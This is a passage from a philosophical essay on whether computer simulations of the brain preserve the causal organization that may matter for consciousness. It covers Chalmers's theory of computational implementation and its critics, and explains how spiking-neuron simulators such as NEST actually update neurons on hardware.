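Godfrey-Smith and Seth also name features of the brain that might matter to consciousness and would be hard to reproduce. Seth mentions electromagnetic fields, fine-grained timing, freely diffusing transmitters and metabolism. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) focuses on the large-scale electrical rhythms that scalp electrodes can detect. These rhythms arise as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes. He says that rhythms and spikes influence each other but are partly distinct.

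Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed each fly a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker more closely. When the researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, one of the brain's own rhythms locked on to that object's flicker instead. This shows that the rhythm is correlated with attention, but doesn't show that it contributes to attention. Godfrey-Smith finds experiments that change a rhythm directly more convincing, and he cites work in which people did better at memory tasks after a device on the scalp had made a slow rhythm more synchronized. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists still regard the rhythms as by-products.

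A simulation can leave out the brain's electrical rhythms if they are only by-products. But if they affect which neurons fire, a model of spikes alone is too coarse, and Chalmers's criterion requires a finer one. A programmer could add a number for the electrical potential in each small region of the brain, a rule for how the cells alter it, and a rule for how it alters their readiness to fire. This might take a lot of computation, but the model would include the rhythms' causal role.

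Godfrey-Smith objects that such a program would only represent the rhythms, whereas a computer's hardware can give the network of spikes "a kind of physical reality". This contrast is hard to justify for an ordinary computer, where a spike and a rise in a region's potential are both changes in stored numbers that affect which numbers the computer stores next. Either the simulated spikes and rhythms both form real causal patterns, or both are only represented. His contrast makes more sense for hardware with a separate device for each neuron, where real pulses could pass between devices without any real rhythm spreading through them.

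He could instead say that the movement of charge matters in itself, apart from its effects on neurons. That would be a reason to reject Chalmers's first premise, because causal topology leaves out what moves. Adding detail to the simulation would not answer this objection.

A simulation can copy the effect of metabolism on signalling without carrying out metabolism. For example, a program can track the level of harmful oxygen compounds in a simulated neuron and make the neuron fire when the level gets high, but it would protect no living cell and break down no glucose. Seth groups metabolism with digestion as a function that necessarily involves particular material properties. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on actually staying alive can therefore say that no simulation is detailed enough. They still have to explain why staying alive matters to experience beyond its effect on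 the brain's signals.

### Approximate preservation

Since no two physical systems match in every detail, a usable principle has to tolerate some difference. Kanai and Ma give this idea a mathematical form. They assume that, for any two systems P₁ and P₂ in some class,

d_Q(Q(P₁), Q(P₂)) ≤ L × d_K(K(P₁), K(P₂)).

Here K(P) is the causal organization of a system, including how it would respond if someone set its variables from outside, and Q(P) is a property relevant to consciousness. The distance d_K measures how much two organizations differ, d_Q measures how much the corresponding properties differ, and L is a fixed positive number. This assumption is called stability. The theorem is that if the organizations of a brain and a machine are less than ε apart, their values of Q are less than Lε apart. For example, if L is 2 and the organizations differ by less than 0.01, the properties differ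 by less than 0.02.

The theorem follows in one line from a strong assumption. The assumption implies that if two systems have exactly the same organization, so that d_K is zero, then d_Q is also zero. That is already the principle of organizational invariance for those systems, and Block would reject it even for exact matches.

Stability also rules out sudden jumps in experience. Suppose that consciousness is either present or absent, and that d_Q is 1 between a conscious system and an unconscious one. Any two systems whose organizations differ by less than 1/L must then be both conscious or both unconscious. If a conscious system and an unconscious one can have arbitrarily similar organizations, no value of L can satisfy the stability condition. Chalmers argued that replacing a single neuron would not abolish experience, but Kanai and Ma assume in their theorem that there are no such jumps.

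Even if stability holds, small differences can add up. Suppose that replacing one neuron changes the organization by at most δ, and that d_K satisfies the triangle inequality. After n replacements, the organization may have changed by as much as nδ, so the theorem guarantees only that Q changes by at most Lnδ. For a hundred billion neurons, this bound is informative only if δ is extremely small. The actual change may be much smaller if the differences cancel out or the brain corrects them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee either.

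Kanai and Ma don't supply a value for L or a settled way to measure the distances. They suggest that d_K might combine several quantities, including differences in the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Including those differences would suit Chalmers's reply about noise, because they compare what two systems are likely to do. Kanai and Ma also say that if tiny physical differences have large effects on experience, d_K must include them. They therefore leave the grain problem open, because choosing d_K means deciding which details count and how much.

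Measuring d_K for a brain and a computer also requires knowing each system's parts and states. We can identify neurons in a brain, but in the computer someone has to specify which physical states count as the state of each simulated neuron.

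## When does a physical system implement a computation?

The claim that a simulation has the brain's causal structure has no definite meaning without a rule about which physical states of the computer can count as states of its simulated neurons. Without such a rule, one could record a brain and the computer for the same minute, then pair whatever the computer was doing at each moment with whatever the brain was doing. The match would be perfect, but the same method would match a bucket of water to the brain just as well.

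Chalmers's rule is a theory of implementation. Under this rule, a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. One describes the brain's causal topology as an abstract machine and then asks whether the computer implements that machine. The theory has to be strict enough to exclude the bucket but still admit computers, which store and move data in ways that no brain does.

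### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton, or FSA, is an abstract machine that is always in one of a finite number of states, with a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example has no inputs or outputs and only two states, A and B, which alternate. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

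1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it slightly.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets don't overlap.
3. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
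4. Map a to A and b to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any other finite-state automaton without inputs. One lists the states the automaton should pass through and labels the rock's successive states to match. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

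Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that legitimate physical states are often collections. A computer's stored 1, for example, may be any of several electrical signals in any of several components. So we can't dismiss a and b as arbitrary just because they are collections. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out only states like a and b, so he looks for the mistake elsewhere.

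Searle gives a less formal version of Putnam's argument, in which the wall behind his desk implements the word processor Wordstar. A wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, all in motion, and Searle thinks some pattern among them must have the program's structure. He also concludes that computation exists only relative to an observer. Putnam's argument is stronger because it includes a method for finding such a pattern, while Searle does not show that one exists.

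### A clock and a dial

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton, but its rules also cover what would happen in other circumstances. Whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must move to a state that maps to B. The rock doesn't meet these conditions. A slightly different disturbance at 12:03 might have sent it into a state that is neither a nor b. And if the automaton also had a rule from C to D that this run never used, nothing in the rock would correspond to that rule.

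But Chalmers then shows that both failures are easy to repair. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably steps through a series of states without repeating any, whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D. One can map the object's states to it like this:

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
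|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

State A is now "dial at 1 and clock on an odd tick". Whenever the object is in that state, the next tick reliably takes it to B. If someone had set the dial to 2, the object would have alternated between C and D, as the rules require. With enough dial positions and ticks, the same method works for every FSA without inputs. Almost anything has a clock and a dial, and one can put a wristwatch inside any object that lacks them.

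Many philosophers had assumed that requiring reliable, counterfactual transitions would defeat Putnam's argument, and Sprevak notes that Chalmers himself had once said this requirement was enough. The clock and dial example shows that it isn't. Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata themselves. An FSA without inputs has almost no structure, no more than a wind-up toy, because there is only one path forward from any state.

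Inputs make the paths branch, and a clock and dial can't follow the branches because inputs don't affect them. However, Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every FSA that has the same input-output behaviour. Each history of inputs leaves the record in a different physical state, so one can map that state to whatever state the automaton should have reached by then. For example, one machine might output 0 for every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. With a dial and an input record attached, the first machine implements the same FSA as the second. Any two people who behave alike would also implement the same FSAs if each carried a video camera and a dial. This is a problem for Chalmers, who thinks that what happens between input and output matters to the mind.

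### Automata with separate parts

The state of an FSA is a single label with no internal structure. Chalmers therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), whose states are lists of values. A CSA with n components has a state [S₁, …, Sₙ], in which each component takes one of a finite number of values. Each component i has a rule Fᵢ that gives its next value from the whole current list and any inputs. According to Chalmers, a physical system implements the CSA if it meets three conditions:

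1. One can divide the system into n distinct physical regions, one for each component.
2. For each region i, there is a mapping fᵢ from its physical states to the values of component i. There are similar mappings for inputs and outputs.
3. For every possible state and input of the CSA, if the regions are in physical states s₁, …, sₙ that map to that state, this reliably causes each region i to enter a physical state sᵢ′ such that

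fᵢ(sᵢ′) = Fᵢ(f₁(s₁), …, fₙ(sₙ), input).

Any outputs must also map to the ones the CSA specifies.

The two neurons that excite each other can be described as a CSA with two components. Each component is on (1) or off (0), and each takes the state the other had a moment before. This gives four transitions: [0,0] leads to [0,0], [1,0] to [0,1], [0,1] to [1,0], and [1,1] to [1,1].

Suppose we try to implement this pair with two watches in separate boxes, counting an odd tick as on and an even tick as off. If the first watch starts on an odd tick and the second on an even one, they alternate between [1,0] and [0,1], as the neurons would. But if someone moves the second watch forward by one tick at [1,0], the state becomes [1,1]. The neurons would then both stay on, whereas the watches both go to an even tick, which is [0,0]. Relabelling the ticks doesn't help, because the first watch's next state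 has to depend on whether the second is on or off, and the second watch has no effect on the first.

The requirement of distinct regions is essential. Sprevak shows how to turn any CSA into an FSA by coding its list of values as a single number, with each value as the power of a successive prime. The state [2,1,3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³, or 1,500, and anyone can recover the list by factorizing. A single clock and dial could then implement the FSA, and without the requirement of distinct regions it would implement the CSA too. Chalmers proves the same point more generally. If one global mapping is allowed to determine the value of every component, the components are no longer interacting parts.

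### Ten to the power of a thousand conditions

To show how demanding his definition is, Chalmers considers a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, which gives 10^1000 possible states. The definition imposes at least one transition condition for each state, and each condition specifies one next state out of 10^1000. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all these conditions is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), which is 1 followed by 10^1003 zeros. Chalmers grants that nobody can strictly prove that a wall doesn't implement the CSA, since every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. But he thinks anyone who believes that a wall does implement it needs a remarkably strong argument.

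The estimate applies to a mapping chosen before looking at how the system behaves. Putnam chooses his mapping afterwards, to fit the behaviour, so the number of available mappings also matters. Suppose a system has M physical states, its transitions are random, and each state can be given any of 10^1000 labels. There are then (10^1000)^M mappings. Under a typical mapping, each physical state has roughly a one in 10^1000 chance of leading to a correctly labelled successor, so the chance that all M do is about one in (10^1000)^M. Multiplying this chance by the number of mappings, we should expect about one mapping to work, so it would not be very surprising if some mapping did.

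Requiring separate regions leaves much less freedom in how to label physical states. If each of the 1,000 regions has ten physical states, there are at most 10^10 ways to label the states of one region and 10^10,000 ways to label those of the whole system. This is negligible compared with a number with 10^1003 zeros. The huge improbability therefore depends on requiring distinct regions as well as on the number of conditions. It also depends on the transitions being random, so a system with a suitable structure might still meet the conditions for the wrong reasons.

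### Is the demand for separate regions too loose?

Chalmers found such a system himself. Suppose that at each step, every region copies the states of all the regions, along with any input. A system in the state [a,b,c] that receives input I moves to [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each region now contains enough information to determine what value its component should have, so one can label its states accordingly, and the transitions are correct even if someone sets the regions independently. But the records at least triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length, and the system is larger than the known universe. A brain has far more than three components, so a false implementation of its CSA would reach that size within a fraction of a second.

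Chalmers is satisfied that no physically possible system will implement a complex CSA in this way. He still thinks his definition should exclude the copying system, and he suggests two possible additional requirements. A uniform causal mechanism should underlie each transition, and the states should be causally relevant to what the system does. He leaves both for future work.

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* describes a false implementation that uses a scale and weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grams, each with its own spot on the pan. Every combination of weights gives a different total from 0 to 255, so the combinations represent the binary numbers in that range. The pointer's position is mapped to 1 if the total is prime and to 0 otherwise. The weights and the pointer occupy distinct regions, and the scale would respond correctly to all 256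 combinations, so by Chalmers's definition it tests numbers for primality in a single step, even though the person who listed the 54 prime positions did the testing.

The scale example poses little problem for large computations, because the mass it needs grows exponentially. With 100 weights, starting at one gram and doubling each time, the total would be over 200 times the mass of the Earth. But the example shows that occupying separate regions is not the right test of whether parts are independent, even for small, ordinary objects.

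Mallah proposes two rules about information to replace the test. First, a component's physical state must not reveal more about the earlier values that produced it than its formal value does. The scale breaks this rule because the pointer's position reveals exactly which weights were on the pan, while the value "prime" does not. Second, a component's physical state must not reveal the current values of the other components. These rules also exclude the copying system and the clock and dial. Because real devices can keep slight physical traces of the past, Mallah allows physical values to be sorted into ranges that don't overlap, such as high and low voltages, and the rules to be applied to those ranges.

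Two critics think the CSA account fails even without special devices. One of them, Sprevak, imagines dividing an ordinary object into regions that share borders. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any FSA, and one can treat events at the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs. The whole object then seems to implement any CSA. Sprevak adds that it isn't hard to make the transitions hold in counterfactual cases, but the example of the two watches suggests that this is hard. To respond properly to its neighbours, a region has to register their states, including whatever they have registered, which is how the copying system grows.

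Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those that CSAs were meant to avoid. The starting state of such a CSA determines its whole future, so if each region of a physical system has a clock and a permanent record of that state, the region can be labelled correctly at every tick without growing. Chalmers's definition excludes this system because it requires the parts to be independently variable. If someone changes the record in only one region, the regions will follow different histories, and their next states will generally be wrong. A definition that required only distinct regions, and tested only the states the system could reach by itself, would count the system as an implementation.

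In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Egan (2012) offers a more practical way to exclude deviant mappings. She says that one must identify the relevant physical structure independently of the computation it is supposed to implement, which one can do by looking at what uses its states. Even if a rock's microscopic states mirror addition, nobody could use the rock as a calculator, because no user could tell those states apart. She argues likewise that differences in a brain mechanism's outputs matter only if other neural processes respond to them.

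Egan's suggestion also helps with the scale. The pointer positions for 2, 3, 5 and 7 grams have no common effect, so only the list of primes groups them together. In a computer that tests for primes, the answer "prime" is a particular voltage, and the next circuit reacts to it in the same way whatever the number was. This comes close to the uniformity and causal relevance that Chalmers wanted, and it doesn't depend on where anything is located.

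### Is it too strict for real computers?

Sprevak also argues that a system can implement a CSA even if its components share a region. An AM radio band carries many signals through the same space at different frequencies. Early computers stored data in mercury delay lines, as pulses that travelled through the same tube and differed only in timing. Mallah gives a more abstract example, a grid in which only one bit is on at a time. That bit's row and column are separate facts about the grid, although both depend on all of the grid's bits. Mallah's second rule would exclude this case, so he relaxes it. Under the relaxed rule, the row and column are independent because swapping columns doesn't change the row number and swapping rows doesn't change the column number.

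The most important case for brain simulation is virtual memory, which Chalmers himself raised in 1996. Suppose memory location 7 holds the number for a simulated neuron. The operating system may move this number to location 12 and later use location 7 for a different neuron. The computer keeps track of the number with a pointer, which is a stored number that gives the location of another. The neuron then has no region of its own, so under Chalmers's definition the computer doesn't implement the brain's CSA. It would be strange if a simulation lost the brain's causal topology just because the operating system had moved numbers around in memory.

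Chalmers suggests either a more flexible test of independence or a two-stage definition. In the first stage, the computer implements a more complicated CSA whose components are the memory locations and pointers, each with its own region. In the second stage, one shows mathematically how this CSA is related to the brain's. The value of a simulated neuron is then the number stored at the location its pointer gives.

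The two-stage definition can handle moving data, but it needs a limit on which mathematical relations are allowed. Otherwise, one could find a brain's CSA in almost any rich computation by choosing a complicated enough relation. Following a pointer seems harmless because the rule is the same whatever number is stored there, whereas the rule for the scale needs a list of primes. In Mallah's stricter version, a physical system that implements one computation also implements any second computation that the first implements, provided the components are properly independent at both stages.

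Sprevak thinks the idea of independent components is right but doubts that distinct regions can explain what makes components independent. He would explain their independence by what the various physical features represent. Chalmers deliberately leaves representation out of his definition because philosophers understand it too poorly to base a theory of computation on it. Many random sets of rules for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, have no sensible interpretation, but a physical device could still carry them out.

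### What a CSA leaves out

Chalmers says that one can redescribe any other kind of computation as a CSA. Sprevak accepts that the redescription can preserve what a machine computes, but he argues that it loses information about how the machine works. A Turing machine has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data, but in a CSA both become entries in one list. The head also has to move one square at a time, whereas a CSA's rule can depend on any component directly. One could add labels to the CSA to record these features, but each type of machine would need different labels.

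Brown similarly objects that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, because a component's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. This objection matters less for a brain than for a Turing machine. In a CSA that describes a brain neuron by neuron, each neuron's rule depends mainly on the cells connected to it, so most of the brain's processing appears as interaction between components. The objection is more serious for a coarse CSA, where one component might stand for a whole region of the cortex and the CSA would not show any of the processing inside that region.

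Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, objects that machines with the same CSA can have different causal structures. He imagines a worn Turing machine made of steel and rubber that tears its paper tape. An engineer's drawing would help predict the tear, but the list of states and rules would not. His other example is a laptop that runs old Macintosh software through an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine's hardware. The emulator can break down, but a real Macintosh doesn't have one. Miłkowski also points out that psychologists use reaction times to decide which process a brain is carrying out, and that standard models of computation don't specify how long a step takes.

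Scheutz (2001) reaches a related conclusion formally in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*. His definition of implementation can't distinguish between certain systems that match each other's transitions step by step but differ in structure. For instance, one device might have two "off" states that always lead to the same behaviour, while another has only one. Scheutz thinks this doesn't harm computationalism, but that its consequences for functionalism are unclear.

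Chalmers can concede much of this, since causal topology was never meant to predict whether a tape will tear. Timing is harder to set aside, but where it affects how neurons interact, a finer CSA can include it in its components' states. A better response to the general complaint might be to stop requiring one formalism to cover everything. Rescorla (2014), in *A theory of computational implementation*, proposes that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, so that the system reliably changes state according to the model's instructions. A Turing machine would then need a real head and tape if the model includes them.

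The emulator also raises the question of how many computations one machine can implement. Chalmers answers that it can implement more than one. Any system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones, and his own desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock at the same time. He grants that our interests determine which description we use, but holds that whether the machine satisfies a given description is an objective matter. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories like this one still permit a single system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers had already accepted in his 1996 paper that one piece of matter might support two minds in this way, each belonging to the system together with one of its CSAs.

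On this view, Miłkowski's laptop can implement the old Macintosh's CSA even though it has a great deal of other causal structure. Likewise, a computer that simulates a brain could have causal structure that the brain lacks, as long as one of the many CSAs it implements is the brain's, with stored values that affect one another as the neurons do.

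## What happens inside a computer that simulates neurons?

How the hardware processes stored values partly determines whether they affect one another as neurons do. Most large simulations reduce each neuron to a voltage and a few other numbers, and use a rule to update them. In the widely used leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming current raises a neuron's voltage, while leaking charge pulls the voltage back towards a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops to a reset level.

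### From an equation to an update rule

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used this model for a network with as many neurons as a human brain. If I stands for all the input currents added together, their equation for a neuron's voltage V below the threshold is

C dV/dt = −g(V − V_L) + I.

Here C is the capacitance of the cell membrane (how much charge it takes to change the voltage by one unit), g is the strength of the leak, and V_L is the voltage at which the leak stops. The voltage rises while the current is larger than the leak and falls while the current is smaller.

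A program turns this into a rule for a time step of length h. The simplest way, Euler's method, assumes that the voltage keeps changing throughout the step at the rate it had at the start:

V_new = V_old + (h/C) × [−g(V_old − V_L) + I].

If V_new has reached the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

For example, suppose that V_L is 0, C/g is 10 milliseconds, I/g is 16 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts. With a step of 1 millisecond, the rule becomes V_new = V_old + 0.1 × (16 − V_old). Starting from 0, the stored number rises to 1.6, 3.04 and 4.336 in the first three steps and first passes 15 on the 27th. The exact solution of the equation reaches the threshold after 27.73 milliseconds, so the simulated spike, at 27 milliseconds, is early.

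For this equation a program can avoid Euler's error, because a formula gives the exact voltage at the end of each step. It may still fire late, because in the usual scheme, as Kunkel, Helias and colleagues (2011), in *Fail-safe detection of threshold crossings of linear integrate-and-fire neuron models*, explain, it checks the threshold only at fixed points in time. The two methods give these spike times:

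| Step | Euler's method | Exact formula, checked once per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 27 ms | 28 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 27.6 ms | 27.8 ms |

The shorter step is more accurate but takes ten times as many updates.

Real simulators make small errors in when neurons fire. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* tested single neurons on NEST, a program for ordinary computers, and on SpiNNaker, a machine designed to simulate neurons in real time. Neurons in NEST fired slightly late because the program rounded spike times up to the next time step. Neurons on SpiNNaker fired slightly early, probably because of the machine's less precise number format and the way it split up the calculation. Both errors were most visible with time steps of 1 millisecond.

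In a network, an error in the timing of one spike can change when other neurons fire. Lu and colleagues compared time steps of 1 millisecond and 0.001 milliseconds and found that voltages differed by about 5% over one simulated second, with larger errors in longer runs. *EvtSNN* describes how fixed steps can also let a neuron fire when another should have stopped it. Suppose one neuron fires 0.2 milliseconds into a 1-millisecond step and should prevent its neighbour from firing half a millisecond later. Both neurons are above the threshold when the program checks them at the end of the step, so both fire.

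Researchers often cannot calculate the right time step in advance. Crone, Boothe and colleagues (2018) report in *Time step sensitivity in large scale compartmental models of the neocortex* that researchers have to find it by trial, and that a step chosen for a small network transfers poorly to a larger one.

### Three neurons on one processor

A simpler network makes it easier to follow what the hardware does. It has three neurons, A, B and C, each of which is on (1) or off (0). If A′ means the next value of A, the rules are:

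- A′ = B or C
- B′ = A
- C′ = A and B

The network has five direct links. A receives signals from B and C, B receives them from A, and C receives them from A and B. If only A is on at the start, the state is (1,0,0). At the next step, A goes off because B and C were both off, B comes on because A was on, and C stays off because B was off. From this new state, (0,1,0), A comes back on because B was on, B goes off because A was off, and C stays off. The network is then back at (1,0,0), and it alternates between these two states forever.

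Now suppose a computer with one processor runs this network. Its memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Cells 10, 11 and 12 hold the current values of A, B and C, and the program puts the new values in cells 20, 21 and 22. The processor can't combine values while they are in memory, so it first loads them into its own registers, a few storage elements next to its logic circuits. It then computes a result and stores it in memory. Starting from (1,0,0), it does the following:

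| Neuron | Load | Compute | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 from cell 11 (B) and 0 from cell 12 (C) | 0 or 0 = 0 | 0 in cell 20 |
| B | 1 from cell 10 (A) | nothing | 1 in cell 21 |
| C | 1 from cell 10 (A) and 0 from cell 11 (B) | 1 and 0 = 0 | 0 in cell 22 |

This takes ten instructions: five loads, two logical operations and three stores. The instructions are also numbers in memory, and the processor fetches each one before carrying it out. An instruction to load cell 11 briefly opens a path from that cell to a register. No permanent wire connects B's cell to A's. If a programmer changes the address in the first instruction from 11 to 12, A no longer depends on B, even though the machine's wiring is unchanged.

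The clock is a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. At each tick, the registers selected by the current instruction store the values on their input wires and hold them until a later tick. Between ticks, signals travel through the logic circuits and settle at new values, which depend on the instruction and the values already stored. The clock therefore controls when stored values change.

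A tick is much shorter than a step of the network. The processors in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion ticks per second (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC'26*). At one instruction per tick, the ten instructions would take about 6.5 nanoseconds. A clock half as fast would double that time without changing the results.

### Keeping old and new values apart

The program uses six cells for three neurons because all three rules refer to the old values. Suppose it wrote each new value over the old one, in the order A, B, C. Starting from (1,0,0), it would correctly set A to 0. But B would then copy A's new value, 0, instead of the old one, 1, and C would stay at 0. The result would be (0,0,0) instead of (0,1,0), and the network would never become active again.

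Reversing the order to C, then B, then A doesn't help. The first pass turns (1,0,0) into (1,1,0), and the next leaves all three neurons permanently on. No order works for every state, because A and B depend on each other, and whichever is updated second uses the other's new value instead of its old one.

One fix is for the program to calculate all three new values, copy them from cells 20–22 back into cells 10–12, and start again. Cell 10 then stands for A throughout the run, but the copying adds three loads and three stores.

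The other cure is to swap the roles of the two sets of cells, or buffers. On the first step, the program reads from cells 10–12 and writes to cells 20–22. On the second, it reads from 20–22 and writes to 10–12. This avoids the copying, but A's current value is in cell 10 at one step and cell 20 at the next. For the alternating network, the memory looks like this:

| After step | Cells 10–12 | Cells 20–22 | Current buffer |
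|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0,0) | unused | 10–12 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | 20–22 |
| 2 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | 10–12 |
| 3 | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | 20–22 |

After the first step, the values in these six cells never change, even though the calculations continue and A and B keep switching on and off. The processor overwrites each number with an identical one, and the switching shows up in the record of which buffer is current.

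That record can be an address in a register. In the blog post *Algorithmic Causality*, Wyrd Smythe, a retired programmer, gives a fragment of machine code in which the processor loads the contents of the memory locations that registers 8 and 9 point to. A program can use the same instructions on either buffer by changing the addresses in such registers.

### How NEST delivers a spike

NEST keeps past and future apart by using the delays between neurons. A real spike takes between a fraction of a millisecond and several milliseconds to affect its target. Within the shortest delay in the network, no neuron can affect another, so the program can update them in any order. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck*, describe the cycle that NEST repeats:

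1. The computers running the simulation tell one another which neurons have fired since the last exchange.
2. For each spike, the program looks up the synapses, or connections, that lead from that neuron. Each synapse is a record of a few tens of bytes, with a weight (its strength), a delay and a number that identifies the target neuron.
3. The program adds the weight to the target's ring buffer, a circular row of slots for future time steps. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike with 1.5 milliseconds of delay remaining goes 15 slots ahead.
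4. The program updates every neuron using the input in its current slot and notes which neurons fire.

A neuron's new voltage can safely overwrite its old one here, because other neurons depend only on its spikes, and these take effect later.

### How the machine's causal graph differs

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each part of a system to every part it directly affects. The computer's graph differs in several ways from the five-arrow graph of the three-neuron network, though these differences may or may not matter for minds.

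In the machine, the simulated neurons affect each other through shared circuits. B affects C through a register, the logic circuits and cell 22, and A affects B through some of the same parts. If every result passes through register 1 and a fault leaves that register stuck at 0, all three simulated neurons go off and stay off. In the network itself, breaking the link from B to C would directly affect only C.

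NEST also stores the strength of a connection as a number in a record. The processor uses this number only when a spike arrives, whereas in a brain the strength depends on the physical state of the synapse. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can avoid storing individual synapses. When a neuron fires, the program feeds the neuron's identification number and some other data into a random-number generator that always gives the same output for the same input. The output determines the neuron's targets, weights and delays, so the program recreates the same connections for every spike. Together with a more compact index, this method reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on part of the paper's brain model.

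Events that are simultaneous in the network happen one after another in the processor. Midway through the update, memory cell 20 holds A's new value while memory cell 21 still holds a value for B from an earlier step. The network itself may never pass through a state with that combination of values.

A single value may also exist in several places. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the circuits that do the calculations. On LineShine, each core (a processing unit that runs its own instructions) has a 32-kilobyte data cache and shares a 28.5-megabyte cache with 37 other cores. When a core changes a neuron's voltage, the new value may at first be only in a cache, while main memory still holds the old one. Pronold and colleagues found that caches work poorly for delivering spikes because the targets are scattered almost randomly through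 memory. This delivery takes most of the running time in simulations of large networks of simple neurons.

A simulated neuron's memory address can change, either because the program swaps buffers or because the operating system moves data, as in Chalmers's example of virtual memory.

### Updating only when something happens

Event-driven simulators don't use fixed time steps. *FNS allows efficient event-driven spiking neural network simulations* explains that such a simulator updates a neuron only when that neuron receives or emits a spike. The program keeps a list of future spikes, known as a priority queue, and always processes the earliest one next. *NEVESIM* describes several ways to organize this list.

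This method needs a formula for a neuron's state after any period without spikes, which is simple for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with no input current. If the voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, C/g is again 10 milliseconds and the next spike arrives 7 milliseconds later, the program calculates 10 × e^(−0.7), or about 5 millivolts, and then adds the effect of the spike. Until the program does this calculation, the stored number stays at 10, although the voltage it represents is falling. Spikes can occur at any time, so rounding their times to a step is no longer a source of error.

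In an event-driven version of the three-neuron network, when A turned on, it would create two events, one for B and one for C. The program would then process those events without changing A, so A would be off only in the sense that no new event had turned it on.

Event-driven updating does not always save work. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a standard model of a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. The spike counts imply that only about 25 neurons fire in a typical 0.1-millisecond step. But each spike goes to an average of 3,880 targets, so a neuron receives about 1.2 spikes per step, and updating it for every incoming spike would take more updates than updating it once per step. NEST combines the two approaches, updating neurons at every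 step but using a synapse only when a spike arrives.

Even simulators that use fixed time steps usually treat spikes as events. Linssen, Babu and colleagues (2025) explain in *NESTML* that such an event has a precise time but no duration. Sending only these events between neurons takes less computation than sending continuous values at every step.

### Many processors at once

Large simulations divide the neurons among many cores, so the machine updates many neurons at once, but each core usually still handles its own neurons in sequence. The cores also have to stay synchronized. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, every computer finishes the current step before any begins the next, so the slowest computer limits the speed of the whole simulation.

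Updating neurons in parallel can also cause errors with old and new values. Suppose that a neuron's stored input is 5 and two cores each have a spike to add, with weights of 2 and 3. If both cores read the 5 before either writes a result, one stores 7 and the other stores 8. The second result overwrites the first, so the total ends up as 7 or 8 instead of 10. Some simulators prevent this by making one core wait for the other. CerebroSim instead assigns each target neuron to a single thread, or stream of instructions, so that no two threads write to the same neuron's data.

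Schöfmann and colleagues let several cores work on the same neuron's input by giving each core its own copy of the ring buffer. They used Graphcore chips, in which every core has its own memory. In their fastest arrangement, 16 cores each collect spikes from a different set of source neurons, and the machine then adds the 16 copies. During part of each step, a neuron's input therefore exists only as separate partial sums.

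Messages can also travel in a different order from the events in the simulated brain. CerebroSim sends the most urgent spikes first, but if the network has spare capacity, it also sends spikes with long delays ahead of time. The receiving computer holds them until the correct step, so their early arrival doesn't affect the neurons.

Some machines, such as BrainScaleS-2, have a physical circuit for each neuron. BrainScaleS-2's neuron circuits are analogue, and each has only 256 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that holding all the synapses in their patch of cortex would take over 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

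### How large are present simulations?

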